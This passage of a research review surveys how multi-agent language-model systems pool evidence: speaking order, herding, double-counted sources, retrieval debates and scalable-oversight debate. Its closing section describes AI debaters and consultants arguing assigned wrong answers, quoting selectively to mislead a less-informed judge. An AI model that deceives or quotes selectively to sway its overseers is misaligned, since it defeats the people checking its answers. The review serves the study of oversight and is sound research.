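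Removing links between agents can preserve disagreement, but it doesn't preserve facts in the same way. An agent at the end of a chain knows only what the agents before it repeated. In DelibTrace, GPT-4.1 groups kept 32% of the critical facts on news issues when every agent read every other agent, but only 27% to 28% when messages passed along a chain or through a tree. For Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the arrangement changed the share by at most three percentage points.

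### Evidence from deployed systems

Nearly all of these results come from test questions, and there is little evidence from systems in daily use. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to catalogue failures more broadly. According to Pitre and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 transcripts from seven agent frameworks and groups the failures under system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. Its taxonomy includes information withholding, in which one agent fails to pass on something another needs. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to hidden-profile tasks, but we can't tell from framework transcripts how often it occurs in a company's own work.

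Pitre and colleagues also list a study of 307 cases from ten systems built on two agent platforms. The study sorts failures by stages such as planning, execution and tool use, so it doesn't isolate facts that one agent kept from another. Anthropic's account of its Research feature describes problems with search and coordination but doesn't count the facts that subagents found and left out of their summaries.

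Labelling more transcripts would not fill this gap alone. Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of their 3,211 failures, and tool results or other evidence that agents ignored or didn't share in 300. Agents in most of their debates had little private evidence to withhold, which would keep these numbers low. But a model that reads only the messages also can't detect a fact that no agent mentioned. DelibTrace can, because the researchers know what each agent received at the start. A company would need the same record for its own agents, including every document each one opened, to count what they failed to share.

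## Speed and speaking order

An agent with a fast tool can post its findings before the others have anything to report. If the others read its message before they answer, its view can spread through the group just because its database responded quickly. A record of the documents each agent opened is therefore more useful if it also shows when each document arrived.

### How a fast search becomes influence

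In a variation of the battery factory example, the agents work in a shared channel. When an agent finishes its searches, it reads the estimates already posted and then posts its own. All three agents have the press release and the newspaper report, but only C can open the inspection report. Each agent mistakenly treats every earlier estimate as new evidence and multiplies those odds by its own, although the estimates rest partly on documents it has already read.

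If the regulator's register responds at once, C posts first and says 17%. If the register takes ten minutes, C posts last.

| Register | First to post | Second | Third | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | C: 17% | A: 44% | B: 39% | No |
| Slow | A: 80% | B: 94% | C: 93% | Yes |

The agents hold the same documents in both rows, and the register's response time alone reverses the answer. In the slow case, C's own documents put the odds of reopening at 1 to 5, or 17%, but C multiplies them by A's 4 to 1 and B's 16 to 1. If A and B had listed their sources, C could have seen that it already had all their evidence and stayed at 17%. The result resembles a cascade, except that it depends on the agents' mistake of counting the same evidence more than once.

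An early message can also change what other agents look for. After reading that the factory will probably reopen, an agent might search for the reopening date and never check the permit.

A deadline does more harm because it excludes any information that arrives late, and it may exclude the same kinds of sources each time. Stored pages usually load faster than live databases, so a team of agents with little time will tend to get a company's press release from a stored page but miss the regulator's report in a live database.

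### Speaking first in a debate

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested how much a strong agent's influence depends on when it speaks. They grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, so only the agent that opened the debate gave its first answer without having read another's. The majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The strong agent spoke first in every round in one version and last in the other.

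The researchers used ten pairings of seven models. The strong model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weak one was GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or one of two Mistral models. Every group answered the same 798 multiple-choice questions from four test sets that cover graduate-level science, other academic subjects and algebra. Working alone, the strong models averaged 62.32% correct and the weak ones 41.29%.

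Xu and colleagues measured influence by comparing each debate's result with the answers the models gave on their own. They counted only questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers and the debate ended on one of the two. When the strong agent spoke first, its answer prevailed in 79.84% of these cases, compared with 58.83% when it spoke last. Yet the groups' accuracy differed by only 2.34 percentage points (68.78% versus 66.43%). Both differences were statistically significant.

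Even 58.83% is a good result for an agent outnumbered two to one. Without discussion, the two weak copies would nearly always have given the same answer and outvoted the strong agent. The strong agent therefore led the weak copies to change their answers in most disagreements, even when it spoke last.

The comparison changes more than the strong agent's position, however. When the strong agent speaks last, it follows two messages, and the second weak agent has already read the first. Xu and colleagues didn't test an order with the strong agent in the middle. Part of the 21-point gap may therefore come from speaking after two weak agents have agreed, which would matter less in a group whose early speakers disagreed.

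Speaking order mattered less when the strong model was much better than the weak one. For each additional percentage point between their solo scores, the advantage of speaking first shrank by about 0.39 points. Extrapolating this trend to two equally able models gives an advantage of about 29 points, although the experiment included no such pair. Many real teams consist of copies of one model with different documents, so speaking order may affect them more than it affected the groups in the experiment.

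### Why accuracy changed so little

The accuracy score covers every question, but the influence score covers only about 450 of every 1,000. The strong agent's answer prevailed on about 359 of those 450 when it spoke first and 265 when it spoke last, so speaking order changed which side won on about 94. The number of correct answers per 1,000 questions changed by only 23.

When the group switches to the strong agent's answer, it gains a correct answer if the strong agent is right, loses one if the weak agents were right, and sees no change if both sides were wrong. For example, the 94 questions would produce a net gain of 23 correct answers if the strong agent was right on 45, the weak agents were right on 22 and nobody was right on 27.

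The change is still smaller than expected from the models' solo scores. On its own, the strong model gets about 210 more questions right per 1,000 than the weak one, all from questions they answer differently. If those were roughly the 450 in the influence score, its lead on them was about 47 in every 100. At that rate, 94 disagreements would have added 44 correct answers instead of 23. The strong agent may have deferred more often when its own answer was doubtful, so that order mattered most where its advantage was smallest. Order could also have affected some questions outside the 450.

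Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last in the speaking order and tried to restore its influence by telling agents to be more or less agreeable.

| Strong agent's position and instructions | Its influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, no special instructions | 79.84% | 68.78% |
| Last, no special instructions | 58.83% | 66.43% |
| Last, told to be disagreeable | 68.38% | 68.08% |
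| Last, told to be disagreeable, with agreeable weak agents | 71.43% | 67.23% |
| Last, told to be agreeable | 47.76% | 61.30% |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered most of the lost accuracy. Also making the weak agents agreeable gave the strong agent even more influence but lowered accuracy, which suggests that the weak agents' objections were sometimes useful. Accuracy fell the most when an agreeable strong agent spoke last, leaving the group slightly less accurate than the strong model working alone.

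All the agents in this experiment saw the same question, and the strong one had better reasoning rather than better evidence. A slow agent that returns with an inspection report can show the others something they haven't read, which might overcome a late start more easily than a better argument does. But the other agents would already have committed to an answer, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to the report.

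### Buying agents that take the first offer

Response speed appears to matter a great deal when a single agent chooses between offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. A buying agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one.

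Buying agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. Qwen3-4B, a small model, favoured the business in third place. The first three models seem able to compare items that arrive together, so the problem may be that they act before the remaining offers come in.

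Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market would gain more from responding quickly than from improving what they sell. But the test of search results used identical businesses, and if the proposals were also interchangeable, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first. Another of their experiments, in which the businesses differed, gives some reason for concern. When the buying agents received 100 search results instead of three, the value they obtained for customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists brought in more poor early proposals, which the agents accepted. Longer lists also put more irrelevant text in the agents' context, so the two possible causes are hard to tell apart.

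Unlike a deliberating group, a buyer agent decides alone, and once it pays, a late offer cannot change its choice. The sellers are rivals, so they have no reason to pool what they know or to admit that another business is a better fit. In a debate, a late fact can still change the conclusion because the agents get another turn.

The closest parallel in a research team is a lead agent that starts writing its answer when the first subagent reports back. If it behaved like these buyers, it would ignore most of what arrived later. Anthropic's lead agents avoid this by waiting for every subagent in a batch to report back.

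### The first thirty choices in the Music Lab

In larger groups, early choices can matter because later agents see how popular each option has become. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this with people in 2006 through their Music Lab experiment. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the visitors into separate "worlds", most of which showed how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

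*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent received a short description of a person with particular musical tastes and read the titles of 48 newly generated songs. It picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

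For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any counts. Their choices show how appealing each song is to that model without social influence. In another 16 worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

Hashemi and colleagues then compared each song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations with its share of all later ones in the same world. A correlation of 1 would mean the early shares predicted the later ones perfectly. Across the 13 models, the correlation ranged from 0.758 to 0.979 with titles in random order and from 0.792 to 0.998 with popular songs first. The table lists these figures alongside the correlation between a song's share in the worlds with counts and its appeal without counts.

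| | Random order: first 30 | Random order: appeal | Popular first: first 30 | Popular first: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.316 | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.557 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.889 | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | 0.765 | 0.666 | 0.792 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.792 | 0.305 | 0.998 | 0.118 |

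A high figure for the first 30 agents doesn't prove that later agents copied them. If agents running the same model all like the same songs anyway, the choices of the first 30 will predict the choices of the next 690 fairly well. The models' tastes were more uniform than people's, since their recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs even when no counts were visible.

The first 30 choices usually predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did. When popular songs came first, this was true of all 13 models, and the correlation with later popularity was higher for early choices than for appeal by an average of 0.19 in models that reason before answering and 0.60 in the rest. With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost entirely determined which songs became popular, and appeal had little effect. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only when popular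 songs came first.

The parallel worlds give more direct evidence of copying. Without counts, two groups of agents running the same model recommended nearly the same songs, but with counts, their recommendations diverged for every model. The researchers call this divergence unpredictability. It was, on average, more than twice the human level in models that don't reason before answering.

Models that scored higher on a general index of ability departed less from their independent choices in worlds with counts. The rank correlation was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55, just short of statistical significance, when the order was random. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people when popular songs came first. The trend rests on 13 models, and the most capable ones also reason before answering, so it is unclear whether ability or reasoning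 explains it. The trend doesn't appear in the first-30 figures, which stayed high for capable models too.

Early mistakes also lasted longer among the models. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, people's choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. The models did not consistently make this correction, and the more capable ones were not reliably better at it. The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to music, decided how many songs to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them.

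The experiment tests copying rather than joint reasoning, because a song has no correct rating and the agents never exchanged reasons. An agent could recommend only songs it had already picked from the list of titles, and the counts influenced that first choice too. Research agents would be limited in the same way if they decided which pages to open by how many colleagues had cited them. Letting the agents examine 12 songs instead of four reduced both the departure from independent choices and the differences between worlds, but didn't eliminate them.

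### Where order fades or favours the latecomer

Other experiments found that an early lead disappears, or that the last view has the most influence. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all running on Llama 3.2, debated American political questions in all six possible speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of argument and a closing statement. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated each agent's attitude on a seven-point scale.

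Speaking order significantly affected the average ratings for abortion, climate change and gun violence. In their opening statements and early rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whichever agent had opened.

This suggests that a first speaker's advantage can fade over a long debate, though Bandaru and colleagues report no statistical test of this. Their agents had fixed political identities to return to, unlike agents trying to find the right answer to a question. The format may also have contributed, since in a separate test the agents' attitudes shifted more at the end when they knew they were making closing remarks. In the debates by Xu and colleagues, agreement between agents had largely levelled off by round four, so more rounds would probably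 have done little to help a strong agent that spoke last.

Hota and Jokinen (2025) conclude in *NomicLaw* that a mix of models weakens the first mover's advantage. Their agents proposed legal rules for dilemmas about AI, justified them and voted over five rounds. The rule of the "round-one proposer" eventually prevailed in 12% of runs with ten different open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2, and in 25% of runs with five copies of one model.

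Group size explains most of that contrast. If every agent had an equal chance, a given member would win 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. Both results are a little above chance. In the mixed groups, a quarter of rounds also ended without a winner, which would put chance nearer 8%. Since every agent made a proposal in every round, the "first mover" probably didn't have much of a head start. The experiment is weak evidence either for or against first-speaker bias.

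Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that debate was more accurate when the agents with correct answers were listed last. Their agents all answered at the same time, then read each other's answers in a list before revising their own. The researchers knew the correct answers and used them to order the list. Compared with ordinary debate, this order raised accuracy by 22.8% for Qwen2.5-3B on both a logic task and a geometry task. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were only 3.2% to 4.0%, so the effect may be smaller in more capable models.

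In a real task, nobody knows in advance which answer is correct, so Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the answer with the most support from other agents last. This raised accuracy by up to 9.6% in their tests. The rule would be risky for a team with unequal information. If only C has the inspection report, the most popular answer comes from A and B, and the rule would give their view even more weight.

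The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues are compatible because they concern different kinds of order. When agents speak in turn, the first speaker influences what the others write, so later messages contain some of its view. When agents answer simultaneously, none has influenced another yet, and the order in which the answers are listed affects only how much attention each one gets. A fast search should therefore help an agent most if the others haven't answered yet. If they have all committed to an answer and the system adds new messages at the end of the transcript, they will read a slow agent's report last, which could make it more influential.

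### Order is not the same as delay

These studies all concern the order in which answers or offers appear. None slowed an agent's search by a set amount to see how the group's conclusion changed. The claim that a slow tool reduces an agent's influence is therefore an inference from experiments on speaking order and the fact that an agent can't share a result before it arrives.

Delay could do more harm than speaking last. In the debates by Xu and colleagues, the strong agent took part in all four rounds. An agent waiting ten minutes for a register might miss several rounds while the other agents repeat each other's conclusions and base their next searches on them. But it might also spend that time reading and post a better-supported answer than an agent that had to speak at once.

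To test the effect of delay directly, researchers could give every agent a fixed set of documents but hold back one document from one agent for varying lengths of time, with and without a deadline. They would need to rotate which agent waits and which document is late, because a late document might otherwise have less influence only because it was less convincing. They could then compare delays that leave the agent's place in the speaking order unchanged. If only order matters, a ten-minute delay should have the same effect as a ten-second one in these cases.

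## Differences in the quality of what agents retrieve

An agent that waits ten minutes for a regulator's register helps its group only if the others recognise that the register is a better source than the pages they already have. If all the agents run on the same model, they can't choose a source by deferring to the most able agent. They have to compare the sources themselves, often from short summaries, and the agent with the best source may be outnumbered.

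### One document per agent

In MADAM-RAG, the debate method of Wang and colleagues, all the agents run on the same model but each has a different document. The method works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question from its own document, without seeing the other documents or answers.
2. A further agent, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's text and either keeps its own answer or revises it.
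4. The aggregator writes a new combined answer. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The aggregator can accept more than one answer. In the example of the two Michael Jordans, it should keep both men's birth years but drop 1998, a false date from an altered page.

Wang and colleagues used three test sets. In FaithEval, each question has one right answer, but some documents contain altered facts that contradict the others. AmbigDocs has questions with several right answers. RAMDocs, which they built themselves, combines both problems. Each of its questions has one to three right answers, each supported by one to three documents. There are also up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant ones per question. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

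The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single agent that reads all the documents at once, which is the full-information benchmark.

| Model | FaithEval: single agent | FaithEval: MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs: single agent | AmbigDocs: MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs: single agent | RAMDocs: MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
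| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Unlike the groups in hidden-profile experiments, these groups beat their benchmark, a single agent with all the documents, every time. That benchmark is low because false documents mislead the single agent too. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini did worse with all the documents than with none (31.0%). MADAM-RAG also calls the model many more times than the single agent, which may explain some of its lead. On RAMDocs, the hardest set, Llama's gain was only nine questions out of 500.

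The aggregator, which compares the answers that agents wrote separately, seems to improve accuracy more than the debate does. With Llama on FaithEval, adding the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points, while letting the agents revise their answers after the first round raised it by 5.3.

### When the good documents are outnumbered

In tests with Llama, Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each answer. One test used 200 questions with two right answers each, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. All the documents were accurate. As the imbalance grew, the single agent's accuracy fell by up to 8%, because it tended to leave out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less, because an agent still represented the lone document.

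Another test comes closer to setting one good source against several poor ones. Two right answers each had one supporting document, and the researchers added one, two or three documents that promoted a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single agent and Astute RAG, an earlier method that groups documents by whether they agree and picks the most reliable group. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy, but it was the most accurate at every level of misinformation.

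A good source can therefore survive being outnumbered, but only because the method represents every document, which protects a lone false document equally. To tell the two apart, the aggregator has to rely on the agents' reasons and on what the model learned in training. Training does not help with a recent event such as the factory fire. The altered pages are also hard to spot because only the answer in them is false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an error more often when it matches an answer they already rate as likely, and a plausible false answer may match one.

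Agents doing ordinary research often have better clues to a page's reliability, such as whether it comes from a regulator or an unknown website. These tests may therefore underestimate how well a group can judge its sources.

### Debaters with different search tools

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives two debating agents different ways to search. One retrieves passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia and the other searches the live web. Each gets three documents per search and decides whether they support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. In the next round, each agent reads the other's answer, can rewrite its query, and then searches and answers again. If they still disagree after three rounds, a judge decides.

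Agents sometimes found the deciding document by rewriting the query. In one debate, a search for a newspaper's "ownership history" returned only partial information. An agent then searched for the relationship between two named companies and found the chain of ownership.

Tool-MAD was tested on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. It was compared with the model alone and with MADKE, an earlier debate method that retrieves documents once at the start. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 47.0% for the model alone, 68.0% for MADKE, and 71.0% for Tool-MAD. The margin of error on each dataset is about six points, so Tool-MAD's lead over MADKE is uncertain. With Llama 3.3 70B, Tool-MAD led MADKE by much more, 74.0% to 56.5%.

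Jeong and colleagues also varied the agents' tools while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. These are averages over the four sets.

| Tools of the two debaters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None and none | 51.8% |
| Web search and none | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia and none | 61.1% |
| Web search and web search | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia and web search | 71.0% |

When only one agent could search Wikipedia, the pair did almost as well as when both could, so the agent with documents usually seems to have won the debate. Pitre and colleagues couldn't test this because they compared teams with retrieval to teams without it. An agent with web search gave much less help to a partner without tools. However, these were pairs, so no majority could outvote the better-informed agent.

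Pairs of agents with different tools did best, probably because they found more distinct documents between them. Jeong and colleagues didn't test a single agent with both tools, so it's unclear whether the debating pairs used the documents better than one agent would have.

### Faithful to a bad source

Tool-MAD also scores each answer in every round. For *faithfulness*, a language model splits the answer into separate statements and checks how many follow from the retrieved documents. An answer with four of its five statements supported scores 0.8. For *answer relevance*, a model writes questions that the answer would fit, and software measures how similar they are to the original question. The debate ends early only if the agents agree and both score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Otherwise, the judge receives each agent's average scores along with the debate.

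Correct answers had higher average faithfulness scores than incorrect ones on all four sets, and using the scores to control the debate raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points. But faithfulness measures whether an answer matches its documents, not whether the documents are true. In the factory example, A and B could score 1.0 by repeating the content farm's claim word for word, and C could score 1.0 by reporting the inspection accurately. A judge would then have no reason to prefer C based on the scores.

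It can be hard to say which source is better. In one of the paper's cases, the web agent found that a police chief named in a claim had recently died, which made the claim false. The test set's answer was still "true" because it came from an earlier date.

### Negotiating with retrieved ethics

Retrieved text can also guide what an agent aims for. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents negotiated how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations among eight hospital patients. One agent retrieved passages from a philosophical work, such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, in every round, while its partner could not retrieve any text. The partner had no ethical instructions in half of the 600 debates and was instructed to discriminate by race, age, gender and social status in the other half. The experiments used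 Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

Rawls argued that a fair arrangement does as much as possible for whoever is worst off. The researchers therefore scored each allocation by the lowest share of needed resources that any of the eight patients received. When the guided agent had Rawls's text, its final allocations averaged 0.668, compared with 0.371 for the partner without instructions. When paired with the discriminating partner, the guided agent scored 0.593 and the partner 0.061.

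Chaki and colleagues conclude that the two agents' joint allocation can meet fairness standards that neither would have met alone. Their main results don't establish this, because they scored each agent's final allocation separately and gave no score for a joint one. In a debate that the paper sets out round by round, negotiation lowered the score for the worst-off patient from 0.50 in the guided agent's opening plan to 0.25 in the outcome. Both agents' final plans also allocated more of one medicine than the hospital had.

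Bad guidance also had some influence. Under all five ethical theories in the main results, the guided agent's score for the worst-off patient was 0.03 to 0.09 lower with the discriminating partner than with the neutral one. Retrieving a text also did not ensure that the agent followed it. The agent's plans scored lower for expected survival with John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, which favours the greatest total benefit (5.17), than with an essay by Derek Parfit on giving priority to the worse off (5.54).

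### Counting one source several times

Several agents can appear to confirm each other when they are repeating the same bad source. Suppose A and B each tell C that inspectors have approved the factory, and both got this from the same content farm page. If C trusts the page and counts it once, C's four documents give even odds of reopening. If C treats the two messages as independent, it multiplies the odds by five a second time and gets 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

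Agents that search separately can easily mistake copies of the same article for independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they checked came from news agencies, papers with a common owner or syndicated content.

They then gave language models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not check the claims against anything they had learned. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true after reading one report, three identical copies from different outlets, or three differently worded reports. Some versions included a note that all the reports came from one story.

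| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three wordings | Three wordings with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Both small models mistakenly became more confident when they saw copies of a report, even though the copies added no evidence, and the note didn't stop them. Accepting a report wasn't in itself a mistake, since the models had no way to know that it was false and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The apparent number of outlets mattered most for Llama, which accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, rejecting claims that it had often accepted from a single report.

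Rewording makes copies harder to detect. Metales and colleagues used software that compares the text of articles, and it caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Agents routinely paraphrase what they have read when they report to each other, so a group may unintentionally hide its common sources. Another detector, which checks whether a report names any new people, places or organisations, caught most of the rewritten articles. In a test on real news with inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of linked copies cut its acceptance of false claims from roughly 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. It also lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

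Newer models can do much better when they know exactly how the sources are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked models for the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact, given three reports from each of two sources. Every report was 65% reliable. The prompt stated how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source, so the correct probability could be calculated. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports if the correlation is 0, 1.70 if it is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if it is 1.

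Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly these weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much weight at every level. When the three reports were fully dependent, it counted them as about 2.9 reports, enough to raise a justified confidence of 65% to about 86%.

Telling a model to count each source once is not a safe general remedy. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when reports from the same source were fully dependent, but less accurate when their errors were independent. In the independent case, Opus and Sol were nearly perfect without the instruction. With it, they ignored useful reports as told and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. In practice, agents would also have to work out for themselves how correlated the reports are. Shao and colleagues cite a medical study by Krishna and colleagues in which models did not always discount reports they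 recognised as coming from the same trial.

These experiments tested single models, but some evidence suggests that groups have the same problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a common feed accepted rumours more than half the time. This happened both when they took a majority vote and when a judge reviewed their conclusions, even though the judge could read the original material.

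### Confident wording and weak evidence

C could also reach 83% by counting the content farm page only once but multiplying the odds by 25 instead of five because A's message sounds so confident. A list of sources would reveal the double counting but not this error, since A does have a source. To catch it, C would have to open the page and judge how reliable it is.

None of these experiments varied how confident an agent sounded while keeping its document the same, so the evidence on this error is indirect. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that weaker models were poor at judging the quality of other agents' arguments in logic problems. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate often turned correct answers into wrong ones and that weaker agents could worsen a group's performance. Both studies mixed models of different ability instead of giving copies of the same model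 sources of different quality.

An agent's description of its source may also matter. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that naming a source changed how much weight models gave to a message, even without evidence that the message came from that source. An agent that writes "according to the regulator" might gain influence without having opened the register. But when Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets, none of the four models accepted more of the false claims, and phi4's acceptance rate fell from 90% to 55%.

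## Debates in which the judge knows less than the debaters

Sometimes the agent that decides cannot check a doubtful message against its source. Researchers have studied this situation by having two debaters who have read a text argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge has not read the text and sees only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. The judge's ruling is the collective conclusion, and the full-information benchmark is how often a judge who has read the text answers correctly.

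The design comes from research on *scalable oversight*, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems debate in front of a human judge. An easy way to create the gap in knowledge is to let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent that has read the text argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In most versions, the judge can question the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a position similar to the judge's. But nobody instructs an ordinary assistant to argue for wrong answers half the time, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable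 Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls it an especially weak protocol.

### Why an informed opponent should help

Suppose the judge in the battery factory case can't open the regulator's register. A debater who has to argue that the factory will reopen could quote the line in the inspection report that allows an appeal and leave out the permit refusal. The quotation would be accurate, and the judge may never think to ask what else the report contains, but an opponent with the same report can quote the refusal.

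If debaters expect their opponents to point out passages they left out, they have less to gain from quoting selectively, and the judge can put more trust in claims that the opponent doesn't contest. This argument assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, and that the opponent has the source and finds the missing passage.

### The reading-comprehension experiments

Early results were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people did about as well whether or not they saw arguments for two competing answers, even when a round of counter-arguments followed.

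In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters argued over hard comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 in quotes that software verified were from the story. The human judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

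Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The estimated full-information benchmark was about 92.5%. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than the humans had and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, so an opponent had little deception to expose.

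The researchers also examined the human debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong ruling, about 25 of each. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46% of these debates, the debater with the right answer did not present important evidence from the story. Equal access lets a debater expose an opponent's selective quotation, but the debater may fail to notice it.

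In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got good results with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The judges were people or language models, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the model judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
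|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The 89% comes from an earlier test with different readers, and Khan and colleagues expect the true figure to be higher. For the language model, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between having no help and having the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

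### What a verified quotation proves

In these debates, a tool compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations, but the language-model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

GPT-4-Turbo also judged debates when shown only the arguments or only the quotations. It was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

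Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Verification, like the faithfulness scores in Tool-MAD, shows only that the words match the source, not that the source is accurate. A match is enough for questions about a short story, because whatever happens in the story counts as true. On the open web, a research team would also need to check that the source is accurate.

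### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

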